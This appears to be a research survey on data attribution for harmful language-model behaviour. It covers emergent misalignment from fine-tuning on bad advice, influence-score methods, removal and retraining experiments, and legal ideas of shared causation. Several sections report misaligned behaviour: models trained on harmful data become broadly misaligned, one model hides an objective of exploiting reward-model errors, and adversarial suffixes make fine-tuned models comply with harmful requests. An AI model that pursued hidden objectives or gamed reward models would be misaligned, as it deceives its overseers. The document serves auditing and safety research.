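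Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 models, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They predicted the margin, which is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. On new random halves, the correlation between predicted and true margins was above 0.99.

They used these formulas to estimate each image's data support, the smallest set of training images whose removal makes models misclassify that image on average. For about half of 300 test images, the estimated set had 250 images or fewer, and for a fifth it had fewer than 40. Retraining without the estimated set confirmed that it was large enough in over 90 per cent of cases. The estimates are upper bounds, so smaller sets might exist. Changing labels has a larger effect than removing images, and 35 wrong labels were enough to cause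 misclassification for half of the test images.

The formulas also predicted the effects of removing deliberately chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images, with a correlation of 0.96. This is strong evidence that adding up weights can work well in practice. Predicting a margin may help, because a margin keeps changing after the prediction is correct, unlike a yes-or-no behaviour. Ilyas and colleagues say they have little justification for expecting a linear formula to work so well.

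### Why random halves hide redundancy

Suppose the training data contains ten copies of an example, and any one of them is enough to cause the behaviour. A random half of a large data set has about a 1 in 1,024 chance (½ to the tenth power) of omitting all ten. A model trained on a half that includes any of the copies shows the behaviour. A researcher who trains 1,000 models, each on a random half, should therefore expect about one without the behaviour, and could easily attribute its absence to chance.

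With no penalty, the weight of an example in such a formula is the average behaviour with the example minus the average without it. When the subsets are random halves of the data, this difference is nearly the Banzhaf value. Each of the ten copies then gets a weight of about 0.002, which the penalty may well reduce to zero. If the subsets contain only 10 per cent of the data, 35 per cent of them include none of the ten copies, and each copy's weight rises to 0.387.

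Ilyas and colleagues saw this with real images. In one case, a formula fitted to subsets containing 10 per cent of the training data gave high weights to a set of near-duplicates that a formula fitted to halves of the data had missed. In other cases, the formula fitted to halves did better. Their explanation is that small subsets reveal the effects of large groups, while large subsets are better for predictions that depend on a few images.

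The threshold case shows why no subset size is best for every behaviour. The table gives the weight of each of the ten examples.

| Examples needed (k) | 10% subsets | 50% subsets | 90% subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.387 | 0.002 | less than 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.246 | 0.001 |
| 10 | less than 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.387 |

An investigator doesn't know k in advance, so it makes sense to try subsets of several sizes. For the bad career advice, the most informative subsets would probably contain 1 to 5 per cent of the examples, the range in which the misalignment appeared. An investigator would have learned almost nothing from random halves. This approach is harder to apply to pretraining, because a model trained on 1 per cent of its corpus may be too weak to show the behaviour.

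Even at the best subset size, the weights don't give the removal sets. If any five of the ten examples are enough to cause the behaviour and each subset contains half the training data, the weights add up to 2.46, although the total effect of the ten examples is 1. The formula also predicts that removing one example from the full set will lower the behaviour by 0.246, but removing it changes nothing.

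### TRAK and the linear datamodeling score

Training hundreds of thousands of large models is impractical. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) approximates the same scores with far fewer models, in five steps.

1. They treat the trained network as a linear model in which the gradient of the network's output on each example serves as that example's input.
2. They compress the gradients with random projections, which roughly preserve how similar the gradients are to one another.
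3. They apply a standard formula that estimates leave-one-out effects in logistic regression.
4. They average the results over several models trained on different random subsets.
5. They set small scores to zero.

On CIFAR-10, TRAK scores computed from 100 models were about as good as datamodels estimated from 50,000 models at finding sets of training examples whose removal flips a prediction. However, TRAK's third step estimates the effect of removing one example at a time, and its last step discards small effects. Either step could leave a large group of examples that substitute for one another with too little credit.

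Park and colleagues also introduced the linear datamodeling score, now a common test of attribution methods. A researcher trains a model on each of several random subsets of the training data and measures the behaviour. The method's prediction for each subset is the sum of its scores for the examples included. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the measured behaviours. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) retrains several times on each subset to average out random variation between training runs, but it still predicts a group's effect by adding up individual examples' scores.

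Hu and colleagues ask whether a high linear datamodeling score means that a method is better at attribution or only that it fits the additive assumption. Redundancy is a clear reason for this doubt. If any one of ten copies is enough to cause the behaviour, a method that gives all ten a score of zero is wrong on only one in 1,024 random halves of the training data, so its linear datamodeling score would barely drop even though it missed the entire cause. Rank correlation also ignores the size of an effect. In the threshold case, equal scores for the ten examples put the subsets in a sensible order but predict the wrong effect for removing one example or all ten. The test is useful for comparing predictions about random subsets, but less so for predictions about removing every copy of something, which is not a random change.

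### STRIDE

*STRIDE*, from June 2026, keeps one model fixed and learns a small correction for each subset instead of retraining on it. Each correction uses the model's activations to shift its predictions, and is trained to improve predictions on the examples in its subset while leaving predictions on other examples alone. To explain an output, the method applies each correction in turn, records how the loss changes, and fits a small number of individual scores that add up to these changes.

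The last step relies on compressive sensing, a technique for recovering many unknown numbers from few measurements when most of the unknowns are zero. In its largest setting, *STRIDE* uses 1,000 subsets for about 11.4 million training examples. The number of subsets needed grows roughly as s log(N/s), where s is the number of influential examples and N is the total. For 50 influential examples, this gives about 617 subsets. If 1,000 interchangeable examples caused the behaviour, it would give about 9,300, far more than the 1,000 subsets *STRIDE* uses.

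*STRIDE* also trains for additivity, using a term in the objective that penalises corrections whose effects cannot be written as sums of individual scores. It defines a subset's effect as the change from removing that subset, but trains each correction to imitate learning from it. The two are the same if effects add up, but not when examples are redundant. If a dataset contains ten copies of an example and any one is enough to cause the behaviour, learning from one copy alone produces the whole behaviour, while removing one copy changes nothing.

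*STRIDE* achieved the highest linear datamodeling score for attributing behaviour to pretraining data in language models of up to 1.38 billion parameters, and ran more than 12 times faster than the strongest alternatives. It computes its attribution scores without retraining any models. But both the method and the test assume that the effects of training examples add up, so the result is weak evidence about how well the method handles redundant causes.

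### Choosing the groups in advance

An investigator who already knows which examples belong together has far fewer combinations to search. Four groups have only 16 combinations, so it may be feasible to train on each one and list every sufficient set and removal set, but 20 groups have over a million.

Clusters of near-copies are the safest groups, because software can identify them from the text without assuming what caused the behaviour. But they leave out examples that train the same behaviour in different words.

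Grouping by source makes sense when the decision is about sources, such as whether to stop using a website. But the way examples are divided between sources can determine which source gets the credit. Suppose ten interchangeable examples come from two websites, and any five are enough to cause the behaviour. If each site supplied five, either site is sufficient, and both must be removed to end the behaviour. If one supplied six and the other four, the larger site is sufficient alone, and removing it ends the behaviour. The smaller site then makes no difference to any combination, so it is not a cause under the NESS test and its Shapley value is zero. Yet each of its four examples is as effective as any of the other six. The result is correct for the two sites, but it doesn't show that the smaller site's text is harmless.

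Grouping examples by topic is riskier, because choosing a topic already involves a guess about the cause. Park and colleagues tested the natural guess that a model learns a fact from the texts that express it. They fine-tuned a language model on short texts, each annotated with the facts it expressed, and looked at facts the model had learned during fine-tuning. Removing the texts with the highest TRAK scores lowered accuracy on these facts by 34 per cent. Removing the texts that expressed the facts lowered it less than half as much, so for most of the facts those texts were not a removal set.

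If the behaviour survives the removal of a topic, the topic may have been irrelevant, or other data may have been able to replace it. Training on that topic without the other candidates can help distinguish these cases. If a model trained only on the medical advice becomes misaligned, the advice was sufficient to cause the misalignment, and the full corpus must contain other data that can replace it.

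## Experiments that trace harmful behaviour and then retrain

Emergent misalignment is convenient to study by retraining because a few thousand examples are enough to produce it and researchers know which ones are harmful. Training on bad advice produces it at higher rates than training on the insecure code used in the first experiments, according to Quanta Magazine (2025).

### Removing parts of the bad advice

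Paulo and colleagues ran an unusually careful version of the test on their 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Before fine-tuning, Olmo 3 7B gave aligned answers more than 95 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning took only about 370 parameter updates, so they could train 12 models on each version of the data, one for every combination of four random starting points and three orders of the examples. Some of the effects they found were as small as 5 percentage points, which a single run could easily have missed.

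Qwen 3 32B, an open language model, graded the answers. Its grades correlated at about 0.9 with those of OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, and slightly moving the cut-off for counting an answer as misaligned did not change the pattern.

To compute influence scores, they needed a gradient for misaligned behaviour in general. They weighted the gradient of each answer by how far its grade was from the average grade for the same question. This cancels what all the answers share, such as being advice in English, and leaves what separates bad answers from good ones. They used EK-FAC for the main scores, but comparing gradient directions at the end of training worked almost as well and was much faster.

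| Training data | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| All 5,900 examples | about 45% |
| All but a random fifth | about 45% |
| All but the highest-scoring fifth | about 40% |
| All but the lowest-scoring fifth | almost 55% |
| A random 5% | about 45% or slightly more |
| The most harmful selection of 5% | up to 60% |
| The least harmful selection of 5% | about 20% |

If the effects of the examples added up, removing a random fifth would lower the rate by 8 or 9 percentage points, a fifth of what fine-tuning added, and removing the highest-scoring fifth would lower it by more. The actual drops were about 0 and 5 points respectively. Training on a random 5 per cent should have added only about 2 points, but it produced roughly the full rate. The harmful data are therefore highly redundant. Each part of a random 20-way split would probably misalign a model about as much as the whole.

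The examples still differ a lot in how strongly they affect the behaviour. Paulo and colleagues sorted them by score into ten equal groups and trained on each group separately. The top group produced a rate about 20 points higher than a random tenth of the examples did, and the bottom group produced one about 20 points lower. In between, the rate mostly fell with each lower-scoring group, so the scores were informative across the whole range.

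### Low-scoring examples are not harmless

Training on the lowest-scoring fifth of the data alone still produced a misaligned model, but adding that fifth to the rest of the data lowered the misalignment rate from almost 55 per cent to 45 per cent.

Both results make sense if training works partly like averaging. Suppose a harmless model would reach a misalignment rate of 50 per cent if trained only on strong examples, and 25 per cent if trained only on weak ones. If four-fifths of the data are strong and the rate is a simple average, training on the full data set gives 45 per cent. Removing the weak examples raises the rate to 50 per cent, even though they would increase misalignment if used alone. Real training is more complicated, but the calculation shows how an example can promote a behaviour in one data set and reduce it in another.

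An influence score describes only the effect of small changes to the full data set, where weak bad advice mostly dilutes stronger bad advice. Training on only the low-scoring examples because they looked safe would still produce a misaligned model. The examples at the bottom of the ranking may be an exception. When Paulo and colleagues repeated examples to keep the number of updates constant, the lowest-scoring 1 per cent barely raised the rate of misalignment, while the highest-scoring 1 per cent (59 examples) produced most of the misalignment.

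### What makes some bad advice stronger

One of the most influential answers advises someone returning to work to explain a three-year gap by claiming to have been undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential recommends a beginners' course in Scrum, a way of organising software projects, to an engineer with 14 years' experience who had asked for an advanced one. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the advice on several qualities, and found that overconfident and clearly wrong answers tended to be more influential. The correlation was moderate, and choosing examples by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by influence.

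In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) looked for the harmful signal in individual tokens. Using a model already fine-tuned on bad medical advice, they scored each token of the advice by how much fine-tuning had raised its probability. They then fine-tuned smaller models on 6,849 of the examples. The models still read the full text, but the loss excluded the highest-scoring 40 per cent of response tokens. The table gives the misalignment rates, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

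| Tokens ignored | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% (3.0–14.9) | 4.5% (1.8–7.4) |
| A random 40% | 8.0% (2.9–14.8) | 6.4% (2.4–11.0) |
| The highest-scoring 40% | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) | 0.1% (0.0–0.6) |

The training signal is redundant at this level too, since removing a random 40 per cent of it made no clear difference. The highest-scoring 40 per cent was very nearly a removal set. Masud and Parvez tried only one size, so a smaller set might have worked.

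In Llama, confident words such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe" were over-represented among the top tokens, and medical terms were rare. Masud and Parvez suggest that misalignment depends more on unwarranted confidence than on the medical content. The evidence for this is weaker than for the effect of masking. In Qwen, the confident words scored highly largely because they were hard to predict, and the same may be true of many other top tokens. Ignoring the loss on the top tokens removes more training signal than ignoring the same number of random tokens, so the models may have stayed aligned partly because they learned less. However, the masked Llama model became much worse at predicting confident words in new bad advice but only slightly worse at predicting medical terms. Each condition had only one training run.

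### Choosing by harmfulness instead of influence

An auditor could skip attribution and remove the examples that look most harmful. Paulo and colleagues tested this with WildGuard, a program that classifies prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. It classified all the bad advice as unsafe, so they ranked the examples by its confidence in that label. Removing the highest-ranked fifth did not significantly change the misalignment rate, and removing the lowest-ranked fifth raised the rate only to about 47 per cent.

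They also trained on a mixture of half bad and half good advice. WildGuard ranked a random bad example above a random good one 99.98 per cent of the time, compared with 91.71 per cent for EK-FAC. (This probability is called the AUC, and guessing gives 50 per cent.) Yet removing the fifth of the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest left a slightly less misaligned model than removing WildGuard's top fifth. Harmful examples differ in how strongly they affect the model, so an auditor who can remove only some of them also needs to know which have the most effect.

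Recognising harmful examples matters more when the number of examples to be removed is large enough to include all of them. Rosser and Lee used each of several methods to remove 6,000 examples from a mixture of 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice and 6,000 benign conversations.

| Method of choosing what to remove | Harmful examples left | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 6,000 | 18.72% |
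| Random choice | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Comparing activations | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Language model judge | 163 | 0.00% |

Removing a random half of the harmful examples lowered the rate of harmful behaviour by only a quarter. Filtering with EK-FAC left fewer harmful examples in the training data than filtering by comparing activations, but the rate after retraining was twice as high. Unless chance explains that difference, the harmful examples that EK-FAC left had a stronger effect on the behaviour, on average, than those left by comparing activations.

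The probe left 1,417 harmful examples, yet the model was hardly misaligned. In the career-advice experiment, 295 were enough to cause misalignment, almost five times fewer. The two experiments used different questions and starting models, but the 1,417 examples were also mixed with more than 4,500 benign ones, so how many harmful examples are enough probably depends on the rest of the data.

A rate of zero may also depend on the questions asked. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on recipes, of which 10 to 30 per cent were harmful fish recipes and the rest benign recipes for other dishes. Mixing in benign recipes suppressed misalignment on ordinary questions, but the misalignment reappeared when the questions contained cues related to the harmful recipes. The 163 examples that the judge missed could have had a similar effect, which Rosser and Lee's questions might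 not have revealed.

### Models disagree about which examples matter most

Paulo and colleagues repeated their experiments on ten models from the Qwen and Llama families. All ten became misaligned, but not because of the same examples. When they fine-tuned one model with different random seeds, the correlation between the resulting influence scores was 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and sometimes negative for advice about careers and education.

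Correlated scores do not prove correlated effects, so the researchers removed examples and retrained the models. Removing examples according to Olmo's own scores changed its misalignment more than using another model's scores did. Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B generally showed the same pattern. Scores from another model still worked to some extent. Models from the same family did not consistently agree more than models from different families.

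If the data are redundant, so that many different sets of examples could each produce the behaviour, we would expect some disagreement between models about which examples are most influential. Small differences between the models may determine which examples have the largest effect. A list of the most influential examples therefore depends on the model as well as the data, and an auditor should not assume that it applies to a different model trained on the same corpus.

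Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, found that scores can fail even more badly when they come from the wrong model. They scored 6,000 pieces of insecure code and 6,000 matching pieces of secure code by how closely each piece's gradient resembled the gradients of a misaligned model's harmful answers, which had nothing to do with programming. The next table gives the probability that a random piece of insecure code scored higher than a random piece of secure code.

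| Model that computed the gradients | Its own harmful answers | The other model's harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B, fine-tuned on insecure code | 0.865 | 0.832 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, fine-tuned on insecure code | 0.604 | 0.247 |
| Mistral Small 24B, before that fine-tuning | 0.431 | 0.502 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, before that fine-tuning | 0.552 | 0.535 |

For the fine-tuned Mistral model, the method connects harmful answers to code that looks unrelated to them. For Qwen, the connection is weak, and with Mistral's answers the ranking is mostly backwards. The scores were also close to or below chance before fine-tuning, so a developer could not have used them as a warning.

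Reddy and colleagues did not remove the high-scoring code and retrain, so these figures show only that the scores can be used to identify the harmful data set. Even that result may partly reflect which examples the models had already seen, since the fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure code but not on the secure code.

### Removing a fifth of a large mixture

Reddy and colleagues did retrain in a more realistic setting. From Tulu 3, a fine-tuning data set of 939,343 examples, they removed the fifth whose gradients were most similar to those of known unsafe responses. They fine-tuned three small models on the rest, then attacked them by adding to harmful requests a string of characters chosen to make the model comply. Compared with models trained on all the data, the attacks' success rate fell from 47.7 to 37 per cent for Qwen, from 38 to 30 per cent for Llama and from 48 to 41 per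 cent for Olmo. Removing a fifth chosen by a language model judge made almost no difference.

All the gradients came from a still smaller Qwen model without any special fine-tuning. Scores can therefore transfer between models for a broad property such as resistance to attack, although they transferred poorly for insecure code.

For Llama, they also varied how much data they removed.

| Share of data removed | Attack success, chosen by gradient | Attack success, chosen by judge |
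|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 35.0% | 36.3% |
| 10% | 33.7% | 35.0% |
| 20% | 30.3% | 39.0% |
| 40% | 39.0% | 43.0% |

Reddy and colleagues suggest that the larger removals begin to take out examples that support safety. If so, removing more data does not always reduce a behaviour further, and an auditor who tested only the 40 per cent removal would wrongly conclude that the data chosen by gradient had no effect. None of the removals came close to eliminating successful attacks, so much of the vulnerability comes from the remaining examples or from the model before fine-tuning.

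### Rewriting examples instead of removing them

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* reports less favourable results for removal. The main behaviour it studied was abstention, or declining to answer questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. From 64,000 fine-tuning examples, the researchers selected the 1,600 that EK-FAC scored as most promoting abstention and the 1,600 scored as most discouraging it. They deleted each set, doubled its weight, or replaced only its responses with stock refusals or stock statements of compliance.

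Across four models, deleting or reweighting the selected examples was no more reliable than doing the same to random ones, and sometimes changed abstention in the wrong direction. Reweighting more strongly or selecting up to 3,200 examples did not help. Rewriting the selected examples to contain refusals was much more effective. OLMo 2 7B originally abstained on 47 per cent of unanswerable questions. Putting refusals into random examples raised this to 50 per cent. Putting them into examples that supposedly promoted abstention raised it to 60 per cent, and putting them into examples that supposedly discouraged it raised it to 63 per cent.

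A second experiment, on refusing harmful requests, had similar results. OLMo 2 7B scored 0.841 on HarmBench, which tests for such refusals.

| Change to 1,600 examples | Random examples | Examples scored as promoting refusal most |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.806 | 0.825 |
| Responses replaced with compliance | 0.631 | 0.416 |

Deleting the supposedly important examples did less damage than deleting random ones. Redundancy is a plausible explanation, because 62,400 other examples remained and the model could have learned the same thing from many of them.

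Rewriting avoids this problem by adding new content, but it does not test whether the original text caused the behaviour. A model trained on 1,600 new statements of compliance becomes less safe because of those statements, whatever the original responses had taught it. The comparison with random examples shows only that influence scores find places where new text has a large effect. In an audit, rewriting a harmless document could have a large effect simply because harmful text is especially effective in that place.

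The poor results for deletion are compatible with those of Paulo and colleagues, who removed 20 per cent of a data set made up entirely of bad advice and averaged over 12 runs. Deleting 2.5 per cent of a varied mixture is a much smaller change. Both studies found that rankings only partly carry over between models. OLMo 2 1B and 7B shared 41.5 per cent of their 1,600 highest-scoring examples, compared with 2.5 per cent expected by chance. Across model families, 12.5 to 15.2 per cent of the examples at the bottom of Gemma 3 4B's ranking were at the top of another model's.

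Rewriting the training documents doesn't always work either. When Rosser and Lee removed the bold formatting from theirs, the fine-tuned model used bold as often as before. This result is uncertain, because a reader of their post replied that removing bold from the right data did help in a quick replication.

### Web documents that did not cause misalignment

The bad advice may cause misalignment by strengthening something the model learned in pretraining. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare models fine-tuned on harmful and harmless advice. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to make an assistant drop its restrictions. Artificially strengthening one such feature in an aligned Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time,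 compared with at most 35 per cent after harmful fine-tuning.

To find where the features came from, they searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated each feature. The results included descriptions of fictional villains, stories about domination, and sarcastic opinion pieces. They then tested whether these documents could cause misalignment. For three features, they filtered the top 50,000 documents down to 1,000, cleaned up the text, and paired each document with a suitable question.

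Fine-tuning on these pairs did not produce coherent misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6 per cent, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32 per cent of the time. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a similar result for poor-quality answers written by people. Misalignment and incoherence rose together, and the misalignment rate was below 1 per cent once the researchers excluded the incoherent models.

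The content of the web documents did affect misalignment when a language model used them as inspiration for new questions and answers. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 27B on these synthetic pairs gave a misalignment rate of 10.4 per cent, compared with 4.0 per cent for pairs inspired by random documents. Pairs inspired by one Gemma model's features also misaligned the other Gemma model. The original documents may have failed because they did not read like an assistant's answers, or because text written by a language model has some other property that matters. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

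The failure is also only weak evidence that such documents played no part in pretraining, because a model that has finished pretraining may have little left to learn from them. Vetter and colleagues do not know whether their four models were trained on these documents, because the developers have not published the pretraining data.

### What fine-tuning experiments leave open about pretraining

All these experiments start from a pretrained model and measure only what fine-tuning changes. If bad career advice mainly brings out a character that the model already contains, the number of documents that created that character could be very different from the 295 examples that were enough to bring it out. Harmful text also made up much or all of the data in most of these experiments, but it may be a tiny share of a pretraining corpus.

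Emergent misalignment may also be an unrepresentative behaviour. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) suggests that it is brittle, superficial and dependent on the distribution of the data. In experiments that alternated harmful and safe fine-tuning, the safe financial answers were much longer than the harmful ones, so the models' apparent recovery may have been partly a response to length.

*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for editing batches of pretraining data and then retraining from a saved checkpoint. This needs much less compute than retraining from scratch, but the model keeps what it learned before the checkpoint. If earlier documents had already taught the behaviour, editing later ones would change little, even if the later ones would have been enough to teach it on their own.

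Full pretraining runs are feasible for testing a few groups of documents chosen in advance. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* pretrained models on data filtered to remove text about biological threats, then fine-tuned them on 300 million tokens of research papers on the subject. Fine-tuning increased the filtered models' knowledge of the subject, but they still had noticeably less than the unfiltered model, so the removed text had contributed knowledge that this much fine-tuning did not replace. A filter for a villainous character would be much harder to define. The documents that Vetter and colleagues found included fan pages, political blogs and first-person accounts of abuse, and a developer would have good reasons to keep most of them.

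## What an audit can conclude about the origin of harmful behaviour

An auditor who reports that certain documents "caused" a model's harmful behaviour may mean that the documents were in the training data, that they would have been enough to produce the behaviour, that the behaviour would not have appeared without them, or that the people who supplied them bear some of the responsibility. Each claim needs different evidence, and when examples are redundant, some can be true while others are false.

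### Four audit questions

| Question | Evidence needed | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Were data of this kind present? | The data from every stage of training, and a definition of the kind | Text search, embedding search, classifiers, probes |
| Would they have been enough? | A model trained on them without the other candidates shows the behaviour, and a model trained on harmless data does not | Retraining on the group alone |
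| Would removing all of them have prevented the behaviour? | The behaviour ends without the group, but not after the removal of equally many random examples | Retraining without the group, with influence scores or probes to suggest what belongs in it |
| What share of responsibility does each source bear? | The result for every combination of sources, a rule for dividing it, and facts about the people involved | Shapley values or degrees of responsibility for sources, and an ordinary investigation of who knew what |

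One matching document is enough to show that the training data included examples of a given kind. Showing that it included none is much harder, because the auditor needs all the data and a search that recognises rewordings. Even then, a search by meaning would miss the number sequences that pass on a trait in subliminal learning.

Training examples can be enough to produce a behaviour even though removing them doesn't change the model's behaviour, as in the career-advice experiments by Paulo and colleagues. Auditors might therefore wrongly conclude that examples are harmless if they only delete data, or wrongly promise that deleting them would help if they only train on small sets.

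A removal test also depends on finding every example of the kind being tested. Suppose a classifier recognises 95 per cent of the 5,900 pieces of bad advice. It misses 295, and a random 295 were enough to misalign the model. If the behaviour survives the removal, the auditor can't tell whether the missed examples or other data sustained it, so the result is only weak evidence that the removed kind of data was irrelevant. A removal that eliminates the behaviour, when compared with a random control, is strong evidence that the behaviour depended on something in the removed group.

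Retraining can show what behaviour each combination of sources produces, but someone still has to choose a rule for dividing responsibility among the sources.

### Three suppliers and ten examples

Suppose a developer buys data from suppliers A, B and C. Their data contain 6, 3 and 1 examples, respectively, that teach a model a harmful behaviour, and any three of the ten are enough to cause it.

If the auditor calculates a Shapley value for each example, all ten get the same score, so A's share is 60 per cent, B's is 30 and C's is 10. If the auditor treats each supplier's data as a single unit, A and B get 50 per cent each and C gets nothing. C's one example is not enough to cause the behaviour alone, and adding it to A's or B's data changes nothing because either supplier's data is already enough.

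| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Enough alone? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does removing this supplier alone end the behaviour? | No | No | No |
| Shapley share, counting examples | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Shapley share, counting suppliers | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Removing supplier A's data leaves four harmful examples and removing supplier B's leaves seven, so the behaviour persists in either case. It stops only when the developer removes both. A developer that tests its suppliers one at a time will conclude that dropping any of them is pointless.

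The choice of unit even determines whether C is a cause, because C's one example passes the NESS test but C as a supplier fails it.

Shares can also change when the training data stay the same. Suppose B splits into two companies, one holding two of its harmful examples and the other holding one. The suppliers' Shapley shares are now 58 per cent for A, 33 per cent for B's two companies together, and 8 per cent for C. B has cut its share by a third by reorganising. C has gained a share because its example and the two held by the larger of B's companies now make a sufficient set of three.

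An auditor therefore has to justify the unit before calculating shares, usually by referring to the decision that the audit will inform. If the developer is deciding which contracts to renew, the supplier is the natural unit. If the developer is cleaning a data set, it needs to know that it must remove eight of the ten examples and that any eight will do, whoever supplied them. Real suppliers also deliver plenty of harmless text, so dropping all of A's data may change the model in ways unrelated to the six harmful examples. The auditor should therefore test removing all of A's data separately from removing only those six.

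### How courts divide a loss that many people caused

Courts have long dealt with harms for which no single person's act was necessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, English and American law imposes liability even when any two of three or more causes would have been enough to produce the harm. When each of several people's acts was necessary, each person is commonly liable for the whole loss (joint and several liability). In cases of preemption, only the person whose act actually produced the harm is liable.

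The US Supreme Court has considered a case in which thousands of people contributed to one woman's losses. Images of her childhood abuse had circulated online for years, and Doyle Paroline had possessed two of them. A federal statute required him to pay for the losses caused by his crime, and she asked for nearly $3.4 million to cover her losses from the whole trade in the images. In *Paroline v. United States*, Kennedy (2014) wrote for the majority that nobody could show her losses would have been smaller without Paroline. His crime alone was also not enough to cause all of them.

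The opinion discusses an illustration from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law. Three people lean on a car at the same time and roll it off a cliff. Any two of them push hard enough to move it, but no one does alone. This is the threshold case with n = 3 and k = 2, and the Restatement counts each person as a cause. Kennedy called such tests legal fictions but defended the principle behind them. Without it, someone who could recover a loss caused by one person would recover nothing if many people had caused it.

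The justices disagreed about the amount. Justice Sotomayor would have made Paroline liable for the entire loss, if necessary in instalments. Chief Justice Roberts and two others would have awarded nothing, because the statute required proof of the loss that Paroline himself had caused. The majority told the lower courts to set an amount that reflected his "relative role in the causal process". Those courts could consider how many other offenders there were, how many images he had and whether he had distributed any.

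Each answer resembles a way of scoring training data. The leave-one-out effect is zero, which matches Roberts's answer. Sotomayor's answer treats every contributor as a cause of the whole, as the NESS test can. The Shapley value divides credit equally among interchangeable examples, and an equal division among everyone involved would have made Paroline's share about $47. Roberts based that figure on an estimate that Paroline was one of 71,000 offenders, and he argued that any fair measure of Paroline's relative role would give an equally trivial amount.

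The majority wanted awards that were neither severe nor nominal, which is hard to reconcile with dividing a fixed total. Roberts noted that most defendants in the victim's other cases had to pay $5,000 or less. If all 71,000 offenders paid $5,000, they would pay $355 million, more than a hundred times her losses. Awards of that size make sense only because the authorities will never catch most of the offenders. Roberts also objected that lower courts had ordered anything from $50 to $530,000 in very similar cases.

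Verdict's *The Supreme Court's Approach to Restitution For Victims of Child Pornography Possession* (2014) explains the majority's reasoning as a choice to fit the statute's purpose, since the usual causal tests would have left the victim with nothing. The American Law Institute's *The Institute in the Courts* (2017) also stresses that the majority asked for judgement instead of a formula. An auditor may also choose a rule to suit a purpose, but should then present the resulting share as a decision about fairness, not a measurement.

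Paroline is only partly comparable to a data supplier, because he had committed a crime, whereas a blogger whose page ends up in a training set may have done nothing wrong. The court also could not find out how the victim's life would have gone with fewer offenders, but a developer can often retrain a model without a group of documents. Auditors therefore have less need of legal fictions to establish what effect the group had.

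Another difference is that the developer chooses the data and trains the model, so its actions come between the suppliers' actions and the model's behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a later person's voluntary act can relieve an earlier person of liability if it was intentional or sometimes if it was reckless, but not if it was only negligent. By analogy, a supplier might escape liability if the developer knowingly trained on harmful text, but not if the developer carelessly overlooked it.

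Courts also treat failures to act differently from acts. In most cases, they hold neither party liable when two failures to act were each enough to cause the harm, although they would hold both liable for two harmful acts that were each enough. Suppose a model would have been harmless only if one contractor had filtered the data and another had added safety training, and neither did. Each failure was enough to leave the model harmful, so a safety audit that copied the courts' rule would excuse both contractors.

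### Audits that used training data

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, tested whether auditors could discover an objective that the researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The objective was to exploit errors in reward models, which are programs that grade a model's answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to its parameters and training data discovered it, and the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. The successful teams combined searches of the data with other techniques, so the result does not show how much the data alone contributed. They also had to identify only the objective, not the documents that were sufficient or necessary to produce it.

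*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an investigation in which Zachary Coalson and colleagues changed the training data. They trained a small language model, Pythia-160M, on a billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC to rank the documents by their influence on toxic output. Removing the top-ranked 10 per cent of documents lowered toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Removing half of the documents lowered it by 33 per cent but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text.

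The document scores had mixed toxic passages with isolated odd words in harmless text and common words, such as "the", that also appeared in the toxic output. Coalson and colleagues then scored small clusters of tokens and penalised the model for learning the worst of them, about 2 per cent of the total. Toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10 in models with up to a billion parameters, with little loss of fluency.

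Toxicity therefore looked more redundant in whole documents than in tokens. However, a penalty trains the model against the selected text, which has a stronger effect than deletion, so the experiment does not show that leaving out those tokens would have worked as well. The small model's token scores remained useful for the larger models, which is encouraging for auditors who can't retrain a large model. But all the models trained on the same corpus, and Paulo and colleagues found that rankings of bad advice transferred poorly between models.

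### What outsiders can examine

In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models have to publish a summary of their training data. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary must cover every stage of training, name the large public data sets and list the main websites the developer collected text from. For most companies, this means the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content.

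The summary does not have to identify individual works or give the exact mixture of sources. Developers can describe licensed data briefly, and they must name other private data sets only if these are publicly known. The EU's AI Office checks whether a summary is complete, but not whether a developer used a particular text. A good summary could show that a model was trained on a certain website, but it would rarely show which pages. It provides no evidence about whether the data was enough to cause a behaviour, or whether removing the data would have prevented it.

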